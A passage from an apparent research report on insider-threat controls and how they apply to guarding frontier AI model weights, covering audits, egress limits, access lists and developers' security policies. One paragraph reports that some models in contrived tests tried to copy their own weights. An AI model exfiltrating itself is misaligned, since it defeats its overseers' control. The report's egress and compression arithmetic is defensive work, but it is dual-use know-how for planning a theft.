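The study's conclusions depend on the order of installation being unrelated to theft. NCR said its installation team's schedule had determined the order, and the researchers found little relation between a restaurant's earlier theft and its installation date. They also repeated the analysis with randomly assigned false installation dates, 60 times for each outcome. At most two of the 60 runs for any outcome produced a statistically significant effect, and those effects were all much smaller than the one found with the real dates. However, NCR sells the software, and it supplied both the data and the account of the schedule.

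Pierce and colleagues found that the same waiters stole less, so the improvement did not depend on replacing thieves with honest staff. Waiters with a record of suspected theft were more likely to leave, but they rarely left within two weeks of a report, so managers had probably not fired most of them. Some managers said firing every thief would have meant replacing much of their staff. Many managers instead mentioned the new software to the waiters or announced it.

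The software seems to have worked mainly by deterring people who stole a few dollars when it was easy. A waiter can stop stealing small amounts and earn some of the money back in tips. Someone motivated by a large payment or a political cause may be much harder to deter.

Daniel Nagin and colleagues (2002) ran a randomised experiment in call centres to test how workers responded to a greater risk of an audit. According to Pierce and colleagues, some workers invented fewer donations, but the study did not measure the effect on productivity. The random design makes it stronger evidence that monitoring changes behaviour, though again for a minor kind of fraud.

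### Audits of Indonesian road projects

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports a much larger field experiment in 608 villages on Java, each about to surface a dirt road with money from a national programme. A typical village received about $8,800. An elected team bought the materials, hired the workers and accounted for the money, so its members were insiders with authorised access to funds they could steal.

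A village project normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Before construction began, Olken told villages in randomly chosen areas that auditors would certainly come. The auditors would read their findings aloud at an open village meeting, which probably worried officials more than the small chance of prosecution.

To measure theft, Olken had a team of engineers, separate from the auditors, dig samples from the finished roads and estimate how much sand, rock and gravel they contained. The team also asked local suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost with what the village said it had spent. Some material is always lost during building, so he had test roads built without corruption to measure the normal loss.

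In villages without a guaranteed audit, 27.7% of the reported spending on the road was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected one. If audits had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 6% of the time. When Olken included smaller works built alongside the roads, that probability was about 3%. The estimated reduction ranged from 4.8 to 9.1 percentage points across different versions of the analysis, and he settled on about eight, or roughly 30% of the missing money.

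The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the visit itself. Olken found no significant difference between villages that auditors visited both during and after construction and those they visited only afterwards, when the engineers had already taken their measurements.

Even when an audit was certain, almost a fifth of the money went missing. The auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages, but most were procedural faults, such as missing receipts, that would not prove theft in court. Losses seemed to be lowest, at about 6%, where the village head faced re-election within two years and so had more to lose from a bad report.

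Some officials may also have found another way to benefit, by giving jobs to relatives. In the audited villages, relatives of the project's head were about 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road. The auditors checked the accounts and the road but not family ties. Olken thinks favouritism is the most likely explanation, partly because villagers with many social connections did not gain in the same way, though he notes that officials may have hired relatives because they trusted them to work well.

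He also tested whether ordinary villagers could do the monitoring. Hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending raised attendance by about 40%. Some villages also received anonymous comment forms. Neither measure significantly reduced the total amount missing. The invitations did reduce missing wages, probably because workers came to ask about their own pay, but materials made up most of the cost.

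This is strong evidence that a credible audit can reduce theft by people who control a budget. But an engineer can dig up a road later and find gravel missing, whereas copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so inspecting it would not reveal the theft.

### Fraud losses with and without each control

The most widely quoted figures on insider controls come from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. Its report *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding the organisations they worked for, across 143 countries and territories. ACFE asked each investigator about the largest case they had worked on between January 2024 and September 2025, including which of 18 controls the victim had in place at the time.

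| Control | Victims that had it | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Median duration with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | 71% | $84,000 | $186,000 | 10 / 18 months |
| Proactive data monitoring | 49% | $70,000 | $150,000 | 9 / 16 months |
| Code of conduct | 88% | $100,000 | $200,000 | 12 / 18 months |
| Surprise audits | 44% | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 / 16 months |
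| Job rotation or mandatory leave | 27% | $65,000 | $128,000 | 8 / 12 months |
| Hotline | 73% | $100,000 | $150,000 | 12 / 17 months |
| Employee support programmes | 63% | $80,000 | $125,000 | 12 / 12 months |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | 14% | $100,000 | $108,000 | 8 / 12 months |

For each of the 18 controls, median losses were lower among victims that had it than among those that did not. ACFE mostly describes the controls as "associated with" lower losses, but it also makes stronger claims that the data do not support, calling some controls the "most effective" and writing that the presence of a control "reduced" losses by more than a third on average.

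The first problem is that every organisation in the data suffered a fraud. If a control prevents fraud completely, the organisations it protects never appear. This can even make a good control look harmful. ACFE reports a median loss of $50,000 for frauds by ordinary employees and $475,000 for frauds by owners and executives. Suppose a control prevented every fraud by ordinary employees but none by executives. The remaining frauds at organisations with the control would be larger on average, so the control would appear to increase losses.

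A control can also look more effective than it is. Data monitoring may uncover many small frauds that organisations without it never notice. The median loss would then fall even if the large frauds continued.

Organisations that have one control also tend to have others. Among victims with at least 100 employees, 85% had hotlines, compared with 24% of smaller ones, and the gaps for most other controls were similar. ACFE only compares the medians, so the figure for hotlines also reflects audits, training and everything else that larger organisations do.

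The 18 figures must overlap considerably. If the first five controls in the table each reduced losses independently by the amount shown, an organisation that adopted all five would reduce its losses by about 97%, which is implausible. A code of conduct is also unlikely to halve losses by itself. The few organisations without one are probably badly run in other ways.

In ACFE's data, employees whose organisations provided fraud awareness training were only a little more likely than others to submit a tip that exposed a fraud. ACFE reports that they were more than twice as likely, because 71% of the employees who submitted such tips had received training and 29% had not. But 67% of the victim organisations trained their employees, so about two-thirds of the tips would have come from trained staff even if training had no effect.

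Organizations can also have controls but not use them properly. In 19% of the cases, investigators said the main weakness was that someone had overridden an existing control. Similarly, the audit of the NSA's reforms after Snowden found that the agency had not fully put in place some of the controls it had announced.

ACFE's figures are still useful for describing typical frauds, and they may suggest which controls to test properly. Surprise audits look like a good candidate, especially since the threat of an audit also changed behaviour in Olken's experiment.

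### Sabotage countermeasures and past cases

CERT researchers have tried to test controls against sabotage more directly. In 2013, *Four Insider IT Sabotage Mitigation Patterns and an Initial Effectiveness Analysis*, by Flynn, Clark and colleagues, proposed four countermeasures and counted how many of 46 past cases each one fitted.

| Countermeasure | Attack it is meant for | Share of cases with enough information |
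|---|---|---|
| Restrict and monitor remote work outside a person's usual hours | Remote attack outside those hours | 9 of 17 (53%) |
| Extra monitoring around a dismissal or resignation | Attack within 60 days before or after | 57% |
| Block remote logins to an account from machines not linked to its owner | Remote attack through a colleague's account | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Remove every means of access when someone leaves | Attack after departure | 17 of 27 (63%) |

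These percentages measure how often a countermeasure was relevant, not how often it worked, and Flynn and colleagues knew of no organisation that had tried any of the four. A countermeasure relevant to 63% of cases could prevent at most that share, and only if it never failed.

Even the ceilings are uncertain, because many case files lacked the necessary details. Only 27 of the 46 files showed whether the insider got in after leaving. The true share is between 37%, if none of the other 19 did, and 78%, if all of them did. For remote attacks outside usual hours, the same calculation gives a range of 20% to 83%.

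The test is most informative about removing access, because we know without an experiment that a former employee with no way into a system cannot damage it remotely. But it is hard to find every way in, as some employers in the 2005 sabotage study learned.

Extra monitoring works only if somebody notices the attack in time to stop it. Flynn and colleagues could date 28 attacks relative to the attacker's dismissal or other departure. Eight began on the day of departure and 15 began later. Monitoring that started when the employee left would have had little or no time to reveal preparations. A saboteur may also adapt to the restrictions, and Flynn and colleagues point out that an employee who can't log in remotely at night can wait until the permitted hours.

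The countermeasures could also cost more than they save. The attacks that matched the second countermeasure caused an average of $18,500 in damage, compared with $278,000 across all the cases with known costs. These averages come from few cases, but an employer could easily spend $18,500 on extra monitoring.

Flynn and colleagues call their results "supporting but inconclusive". They had no figures for employees who never sabotaged anything, and they had not shown that different researchers would record the same facts from the same file. They illustrate the first problem with an earlier CERT analysis, which found that 30% of saboteurs had been arrested before. About 30% of all Americans have been arrested by the age of 23, so the CERT figure alone does not show that saboteurs are more likely than other people to have been arrested.

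### Two-person control

The logical case for two-person control is strong. If a sensitive action needs two people, a lone insider has to persuade, deceive or recruit someone else. In the earlier example of five insiders among 5,000 staff, if the company picks the second person at random, an insider has a less than 0.1% chance of being paired with another insider.

But the control can fail even if the second person is honest. Someone who approves 19 out of 20 requests without reading them will catch at most one bad request in 20. The insider may also be able to choose the second person, and will choose a trusting friend.

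None of the field studies described here measures how much two-person control reduces theft or sabotage. ACFE reports a median loss of $55,000 for frauds by one person and $324,000 for frauds by three or more. Larger groups may steal more because they can get around controls, or larger schemes may need more people. The data also exclude frauds that someone gave up because they could not find a partner.

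Laboratory experiments suggest some caution about controls that require two people to act together. In a 2011 bribery game at the University of Munich, Jan Schikora had some players act as officials alone and others in pairs, and the pairs behaved more corruptly. Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi (2015) asked pairs of people to roll dice in private and report the results, and paid both of them if the reported numbers matched. Honest reports would match about one time in six, but the pairs reported a match about four times in five, which was about 1.5 times as often as people who rolled and reported alone.

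In these games, both partners gained from cheating. But a colleague who approves a file transfer usually gains nothing if the transfer is a theft, and may get into serious trouble. Weisel and Shalvi also found that people lied less when only their partner stood to gain. So it seems sensible to choose a second person from another team who has no share in the project's success and bears some responsibility for what they approve.

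### Nuclear weapons and the personnel reliability programme

The US armed forces have used two-person control for nuclear weapons since the early Cold War. The rule forbids anyone from being alone with a weapon or certain critical parts. Each person must also understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong, so the rule demands more than a second signature.

The people involved must also belong to a personnel reliability programme. Before they start, the military checks their health, conduct and background. Afterwards, commanders, medical staff and colleagues watch for problems such as heavy drinking, debt or severe stress. A commander can remove someone from nuclear duties without proving that they have done anything wrong.

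There is no publicly known case of an insider stealing an American nuclear weapon or setting one off without permission. This doesn't show how much either measure contributed, because the weapons also have armed guards and many have coded locks. There is also no comparable set of weapons without these protections to measure against.

A clean record is also weaker evidence about very rare events than it seems. If the protections were weak enough for an insider to succeed once every 25 years on average, there would still be about a 9% chance of no successes in 60 years.

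Herbert Abrams, a Stanford physician who studied the programme, collected figures showing that it removed about 5,000 people a year in the late 1970s, out of more than 100,000. Some of them may have been dangerous, and removing a heavy drinker from nuclear duties makes sense in any case. But the number of removals, like the number of alerts, doesn't show how much harm was prevented, because nobody knows how many of those people would have caused harm if they had stayed.

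Two incidents show how checks by several people can fail:

- In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles with nuclear warheads onto a bomber by mistake. The bomber flew them to Louisiana, and about 36 hours passed before anyone realised that the warheads were missing from storage. Several different crews should have checked the missiles, but they skipped or botched the checks.
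- In 2014, the Air Force suspended about 90 missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana for cheating on proficiency tests or knowing about it and keeping quiet. These officers worked in pairs and had all passed the reliability programme.

Neither incident involved theft or sabotage. At Minot, each crew could assume that another had done its job, so adding more checkers might not have helped much. At Malmstrom, people in a close group protected each other, whereas two-person control depends on people reporting each other.

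The nuclear record shows that a large organisation can run two-person control for decades if it accepts the extra staff and time required. The record is much weaker evidence that the rule reduces insider harm. The case for using the rule in nuclear settings rests mainly on logic and on the scale of the disaster that a single person could cause.

### Job rotation and mandatory leave

Banks have long required some staff to take a block of leave, often two weeks, while someone else does their work. The rule is meant to catch the many frauds that need constant upkeep. An accountant who steals from one customer's account may have to replace the money from a second account, then replace that money from a third. If someone else takes over the accounts for two weeks, the missing money shows. Job rotation works the same way but keeps the replacement in place for longer.

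Jérôme Kerviel's unauthorised trades cost the French bank Société Générale €4.9 billion in January 2008. He had taken only four days off in 2007, and during a long break a colleague might have discovered the fake trades he used to hide his positions. This judgement, too, is made in hindsight, and he might equally have found a way to keep his accounts looking tidy for two weeks.

The only measured figures for job rotation and mandatory leave come from ACFE. Victim organizations that used either practice had a median loss 49% lower than those that used neither, and discovered the fraud after 8 months instead of 12. Only 8% of victims with fewer than 100 employees used either practice, compared with 32% of larger ones, so these figures have the same problems as the rest of ACFE's comparison. ACFE also combines the two practices, so its data can't show which works better.

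ACFE also lists refusal to take vacations as a warning sign. The median loss was $250,000 in cases where investigators noticed it, against $104,000 across all cases. This fits the explanation that some fraudsters can't risk leaving their desks. But the difference could also arise because long-running frauds tend to be larger and give colleagues more time to notice that someone never takes a vacation.

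Both practices should work best against wrongdoing that someone has to keep hiding. A person who copies a set of files once and returns to normal work leaves little for a stand-in to discover. Rotation can increase the danger if people keep access from their previous roles.

### What has been measured, and on whom

Most of the measured effects concern petty theft and fraud. None of these studies measured whether a control stopped a spy from taking secrets, and such a study would be very hard to design. The PERSEREC collection records about three Americans a year who began spying. Suppose the US government applied a new control to a random half of the people in a position to spy, and the control halved espionage among them. After ten years, researchers would expect about 15 spies in the group without the control and seven or eight in the group with it. A difference that size could easily be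 due to chance, and the researchers would know only about the spies who had been caught.

For espionage, employers must therefore rely on weaker evidence and on reasoning about how each control works. In the table, "none measured" means these sources give no estimate, not that they show the control doesn't work.

| Control | Kind of evidence | Size of effect | Insiders studied |
|---|---|---|---|
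| Guaranteed audit, announced in advance (Olken) | Field experiment | Missing spending of 19.2% instead of 27.7% | Village officials running road projects |
| Inviting villagers to oversight meetings (Olken) | Field experiment | No significant change in the total missing | Village officials running road projects |
| Full, sympathetic explanation of a pay cut (Greenberg) | Field experiment with one factory per treatment | About 60% less extra theft | Factory workers |
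| Theft-monitoring software (Pierce and colleagues) | Natural experiment | Flagged theft down 22%; revenue up about 7% | Restaurant waiters and bartenders |
| Greater use of internal reporting (Stubben and Welch) | Correlation across firms | 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits for a fairly large difference in use | Staff of public companies; mixed misconduct |
| Surprise audits (ACFE) | Correlation among fraud victims | Median loss 50% lower | People caught committing fraud |
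| Proactive data monitoring (ACFE) | Correlation among fraud victims | Median loss 53% lower | People caught committing fraud |
| Job rotation or mandatory leave (ACFE) | Correlation among fraud victims | Median loss 49% lower | People caught committing fraud |
| Removing all access at departure (Flynn and colleagues) | Retrospective matching to cases, plus a strong logical case | None measured; relevant to 17 of 27 cases | Convicted saboteurs |
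| Extra monitoring around departure (Flynn and colleagues) | Retrospective matching to cases | None measured; relevant to 57% of cases with known dates | Convicted saboteurs |
| Two-person control | Logical case; nuclear record without a comparison; cautionary laboratory games | None measured | Military staff; volunteers in games |
| Personnel reliability programme | Operating record without a comparison | None measured | Military staff with nuclear duties |

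## Applying the findings to model weights

The case collections contain no known theft of a frontier model's weights, so a developer that wants to learn from them has to argue by analogy. The argument goes:

1. People who work at AI developers resemble the people in the case files.
2. Stealing weights leaves traces like those other insiders left.
3. An employer that discovers a theft afterwards can still limit the damage.
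4. Controls that reduced harm elsewhere will reduce it here too.
5. So a developer that does what worked for other employers will protect its weights about as well as they protected their secrets.

The claims about people, traces and controls are each partly true. The claim about late discovery is the weakest, because nobody can take back a copied file. This seriously weakens the whole argument, because many victims in the case files found out late.

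### Who would want the weights

Many of an AI developer's staff have much in common with the thieves in CERT's 48 cases. They are engineers or scientists who helped build something valuable and could easily get a job with a competitor.

Model weights are an odd thing for an engineer to take to a rival. The engineer wants code, notes and experimental results that will help in the new job. The rival already has its own models, and if it secretly served customers with someone else's, outsiders might recognise the model from its answers. Linwei Ding took documents about hardware and software but did not take any models.

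Stolen weights are worth most to someone who can't train a comparable model, such as a criminal group, a company short of computing power or a government whose own developers are behind. They also appeal to people who want to publish them on principle. The case files include few thieves of these kinds, partly because well-trained spies are the hardest to catch. A developer can probably expect fewer attempts to steal its weights than its documents, but the usual profile of a disappointed engineer with a new job won't help much in predicting who will try to steal the weights.

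Many AI researchers hold shares worth far more than the $150,000 that a research engineer in one of CERT's cases received for his employer's secrets. This wealth should make them harder to bribe, although a government can raise its offer and many spies don't act for money.

AI agents now hold some of the access that developers used to give only to staff, but the insider threat case files don't cover them. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) notes that most US government frameworks on insider risk refer to a person, so programmes that follow them may overlook a model with the same permissions. In contrived research tests, some models have tried to copy their own weights elsewhere, although such tests don't show how a model will behave in actual use. Most of the warning signs in the case files don't apply to agents, which have no debts, careers or sick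 relatives. Caps on outgoing data and limits on access do apply to agents. Pistillo and colleagues recommend adversarial tests in realistic settings, continuous monitoring, and further controls in case an agent gets past both.

### Why weights are easier to guard than documents

An engineer might open, copy or email dozens of documents in a morning, so a theft of documents looks like ordinary work. In the DARPA records used to test detection software, staff performed about 5.5 million logged actions a day.

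Developers seldom move model weights. A developer copies them to new servers when it launches a model, backs them up and perhaps sends them to a cloud partner, and software can do most of this on a schedule. If there were 200 planned transfers in a year and ten more that didn't match any plan, an analyst could phone somebody about each of the ten. False alarms are much less of a problem when monitoring transfers than when using software to look for suspicious people, because very few honest employees ever have a reason to move the weights themselves.

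RAND focused on weights partly because other parts of an AI system are harder to protect. A model's architecture is small enough for an engineer to remember, and many more people need to know it. Training data often comes from public sources or commercial suppliers, so the developer never had sole control of it. But RAND assumes that a commercial model has to be available online, so the developer can't simply disconnect the machines that hold it.

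A theft of weights would also leave different traces from the thefts in CERT's files. Ordinary email systems can't carry a terabyte, so CERT's 30-day email rule would be almost useless. The thief would need a fast network connection from the machines that hold the weights, or a drive to copy them onto. A drive that holds several terabytes fits in a pocket, so a developer has to combine network monitoring with locked server racks, disabled ports and checks on equipment that leaves the building.

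### Late discovery and two known leaks

Many victims in the case files benefited somewhat from discovering the incident, even late. A court can order a competitor to stop selling a copied product, and a company may recover some of its money, but neither remedy retrieves a copied set of weights.

In February 2023 Meta offered a language model called LLaMA to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people kept sharing the weights and building new models from them.

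In January 2024 an anonymous user published a model called "Miqu". Users noticed that its answers resembled those of models from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then said it was a compressed and watermarked copy of an older model, leaked by an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer. A watermark can help a company work out whose copy leaked, but the company can't use it to recover that copy.

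In both cases the developer had deliberately given copies to outsiders, so a cap on data leaving its own network would not have stopped the leaks. The developer would have had to hand out fewer copies or let people use the model without holding the file. Two cases are far too few to show how often weights leak. In both, somebody wanted the public to have the model, whereas a foreign intelligence service would keep a theft quiet.

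A 2026 incident at Anthropic shows how much easier it is to recover from unauthorized access when the weights have not been copied. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an outside tip that April led the company to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an access key and had used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. The access path had been open for several weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, which stopped the contractors from using the models. If they had copied weights during those weeks, the same response would have come too late.

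Late discovery still has some value. The developer can warn governments and may learn how the thief got in, which helps prevent the next model from being stolen the same way. A stolen model loses commercial value as better ones appear, but if it can help someone make a weapon, it keeps that ability.

### Which controls carry over

Monitoring reduced petty theft among restaurant staff, and it would probably also deter a researcher tempted to keep a few files. It is less likely to deter someone who has already booked a flight abroad, or someone who feels a duty to publish the weights and expects to go to prison for it.

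Controls that make theft slow or physically difficult should carry over better, because they work much the same whatever the thief's motive. Some arithmetic shows roughly how much it helps to cap outgoing data and keep the list of people with access short, and what the benefit depends on.

### How much time an egress limit buys

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a system in a given time. It gives the developer a chance to notice a theft before the thief has finished:

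time in seconds = file size in bytes × 8 ÷ speed in bits per second

Transferring one terabyte (8 trillion bits) out of a network takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, but two and a half years at 100 kilobits per second, which is slower than a poor mobile phone signal.

Compression shortens these times. A thief can shrink 16-bit weights by roughly 30% without losing any information. Rounding each weight to 4 bits cuts the file to a quarter of its size, usually with a modest loss of quality. Miqu leaked in this kind of rounded form.

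| Cap on outgoing data | 1 terabyte, uncompressed | 30% smaller, nothing lost | Rounded from 16 bits to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.6 hours | 33 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 6.5 days | 2.3 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 1.8 years | 7.6 months |

A thief with plenty of computing power might compress the weights further, accepting a badly damaged copy and repairing it with more training. But a developer may already store its weights at 8 bits or fewer, which leaves less room for compression. The safest plan is to base the cap on the smallest version that would still be worth stealing.

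The cap also has to fit how quickly the developer would notice a theft. The CIA took a year to learn that it had lost its hacking tools. At 100 kilobits per second, a thief could easily remove the 4-bit version in that time, though not the full terabyte. A developer that reliably investigates unexplained traffic every week could allow about 3.3 megabits per second, since removing the 4-bit version would then take a week. The developer would be wise to set the cap well below that, because an analyst may need more than one look at the traffic.

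The cap must apply to total traffic across all connections. If each connection can carry 100 kilobits per second and the thief can open 100 of them, the thief can again copy the terabyte in nine days.

A model that serves customers creates another difficulty, because the developer has to send its answers out. At about four bytes per token, 100 kilobits per second is enough for only about 3,000 tokens a second, far too few for a popular chatbot. So the developer needs a separate route for answers, and a thief could try to hide pieces of the weights in data that looks like answers. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) reports building a prototype that checks whether outputs came from a particular set of weights. The stated purpose is to assure the integrity of Anthropic's output, but the check should also make it harder to hide stolen data in answers.

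### How much a shorter access list helps

Suppose each person who can copy the weights has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying to steal them in a given year. PERSEREC recorded about three new American spies a year, in a country where roughly four million people hold security clearances, which would suggest a much lower chance. But its record is incomplete, and few people with clearances have access to anything as valuable as a frontier model.

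If people decide independently, the chance that at least one of *n* people tries is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

For 1,000 people, that is 9.5% a year, and for 50 people it is 0.5%. If the 50 people work under two-person control, a theft needs two willing people. They form 1,225 pairs, and the chance that at least one pair has two willing members in the same year is about 0.0012%, or 1 in 82,000.

This estimate is much too optimistic, because people influence each other. A willing insider can recruit a friend or fool a busy colleague. If these attempts succeed one time in ten, the yearly chance for the 50 people rises to 0.05%, about 40 times higher. Nobody has measured how often they succeed at an AI developer.

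People may also turn against their employer for the same reason at the same time. Suppose that in 99 years out of 100 nobody would steal anything, but in the other year mass layoffs or a bitter split over safety raise each person's chance to 1 in 100. The average for each person is still 1 in 10,000 a year, but the results look very different:

| Who can copy the weights | Yearly chance of theft if people decide independently | Yearly chance if they share a bad year |
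|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people, each acting alone | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 50 people, each acting alone | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 50 people, two needed | 0.0012% | 0.09% |

With 1,000 people, the chance of at least one theft falls because the would-be thieves all appear in the same year, but the controls also help less. Cutting the list from 1,000 people to 50 makes a theft about 2.5 times less likely, compared with 19 times if people decide independently. Requiring two people makes it about four times less likely, compared with 400. Both controls are still worth having. The calculation also suggests a simple precaution. Before announcing layoffs, a developer can suspend access to the weights for everyone who doesn't need it that week. Because this applies to everyone, it doesn't single anyone out as a suspect.

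The list has to include people who can get around the rules. Suppose five administrators can switch off the software that enforces two-person control. Under the original assumption, the chance that one of them steals the weights alone is about 0.05% a year, roughly 40 times the chance that the 50 people include two independent thieves. Closing the bypass would reduce the risk far more than cutting the list from 50 people to 40.

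### Anthropic's controls and the insiders it excluded

In May 2025 Anthropic applied a set of protections called ASL-3 to its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 new controls:

- Any employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.
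- Preliminary egress limits cover the environments that hold the weights. Anthropic called this an experimental control and expected the limits to become low enough, in time, that a thief would find it very hard to finish unnoticed.
- Software controls on company devices block unapproved programs, and some changes to sensitive code need extra reviews.
- Decoys help to reveal intruders. In its 2024 plans, Anthropic (2026) mentions fake model weights as one kind.

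Setting the egress limits also forced Anthropic to work out how data was leaving its systems, which it says improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. At the time, Anthropic was still working to reduce exceptions to its controls and ways around them. The example of the five administrators suggests this work deserved a high priority.

ASL-3 was never meant to stop every insider. Anthropic classifies insiders by their access, not their skill. A "basic" insider has no access to systems that process weights, while a "sophisticated" insider has lasting access or can request it for a limited time. On 14 May 2025, shortly before it activated the protections, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 must address. It also excluded all insiders working for a state, where previously it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

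The exclusion covers the employees best placed to steal the weights. Snowden and Schulte both had administrator access, so they would have counted as sophisticated insiders at a company like this.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the company's reasons in its list of past changes. The main danger behind ASL-3 was that large numbers of people might use an unguarded model to help make weapons. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, was more likely than theft to lead to this. It also judged that the relatively few employees who could steal the model did not significantly affect the risk.

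That argument is reasonable for an employee who steals the model for personal use, but much less convincing for one who publishes it, since the LLaMA leak made the model available to anyone within days. The exclusion is at least honest, because a company that promises to stop its own administrators, and can't, misleads everyone who relies on the promise. Two-person approval still applies to the excluded insiders, and when Anthropic launched the protections, it said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

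### Later revisions at Anthropic

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company argued that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them.

The July 2026 version again covers the insiders whom Anthropic had excluded, but in its recommendations for the industry. For AI that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even malicious employees with the highest access could not use the system to do much towards a catastrophe. The controls would have to restrict everyone, including the chief executive. Anthropic also expects that protecting such a model from theft would take security roughly at RAND's SL4. It says it cannot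 commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic's own plans are more modest. By January 2027, it aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and to have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. Because real threats are rare, false alarms will be a problem for that search too. It will probably work better on narrow questions, such as who moved a checkpoint without a matching request, than on broad ones, such as who seems disloyal.

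In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one or two years. By October it had built trial environments to test how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run some of its models in isolation in the near future. It had put most of the effort into those trials and had not focused on physical security to match. That month it also added goals for physical security at its data centres, which matter because limits on outbound network traffic don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

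### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI described similar controls in a June 2024 post about its research systems. Access to stored weights required approval from more than one person, and network controls let data out only to approved internet destinations. An approved list blocks a thief who uploads to a personal account at an unapproved destination. But an insider who can add a destination to the list, or who controls an account at an approved one, could still send the whole file quickly unless transfer speed is also capped.

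OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, calls for stronger security once a model reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability. It describes that security in general terms, such as layered defences and restricted access, without using RAND's levels.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, also revised in 2025, does use RAND's security levels. It recommends security roughly at SL2 for models that could substantially help people build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. SL2 is surprisingly low for a model that could help build biological weapons, because RAND's SL2 doesn't cover insider threats at all. Google DeepMind may protect such models better in practice, but the recommendation doesn't require it.

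Companies' published policies are weak evidence of what they do. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. Many commitments were too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. The scores cover risk management as a whole, so they don't rank the companies by how well they guard weights. A company may also do more or less than it has written down. The NSA, for example, announced two-person access to its machine rooms but left gaps for years. An outside test, in which a hired team with ordinary staff access tries to copy a decoy file, would be much better evidence than any policy.

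### Legal duties in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act requires companies to adequately protect their most capable general-purpose models and the buildings and machines that hold them. Companies can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a document describing how they manage risk.

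The code requires signatories to define which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders. They are also expected to keep a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, and to check the background of anyone who could gain access to the weights. A signatory may choose other measures if they achieve the same objectives. The register may be more useful than the background checks, because a developer can't protect a copy it has forgotten, and vetting would miss most people who turn against their employer later.

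California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The framework must explain how the company protects unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for that protection, so a company can comply by describing weak security accurately. A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

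The two sets of rules also differ on when a theft must be reported. Under the EU code, a signatory has to report a serious security breach, including the exfiltration of weights, within five days of learning about it. SB 53 requires a report on stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury. An engineer who quietly copied a model for a foreign government might hurt nobody for months. A warning would be most useful during that time, because other developers might be employing that government's next recruit. A developer can report such a theft voluntarily, but doing so would mean admitting an embarrassing failure.

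### The SL5 standard of 2026

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a draft standard for RAND's top security level. It adapts NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, to the data centres that hold frontier models. The first version has 43 controls in ten groups and is meant to make this level of security achievable by 2028 or 2029. Adoption by developers is voluntary.

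The SL5 Task Force (2026), which produced it, wants developers to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, rather than to work at that level now. The first version therefore concentrates on buildings, hardware and staffing, which take years to arrange. More than 50 people are involved, including decision-makers at AI developers, data centre operators and national security leaders, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

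The design places the machines that work directly with the weights in isolated enclaves inside a larger protected network. Much of the research can then go on outside the enclaves, where people need less access. Like a short access list, this limits who can reach the weights, but it uses physical barriers and separate wiring as well as permission software. An administrator who controls only the software would find these limits much harder to get around.

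Nobody has yet shown that a working AI company can operate this way. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the task force, said in *Security* that it aims to give American developers the option of SL5 within three years. Whether they take it will probably depend on how much the enclaves slow research, which Anthropic's trial environments are meant to measure.

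## Applying the findings to algorithmic secrets

The enclaves in the draft SL5 standard might keep a file of weights inside a building, but the researchers who work there still leave each day knowing how they trained the model. A few sentences about a method can be valuable to a thief, who would need nearly the whole file of weights for it to be worth anything.

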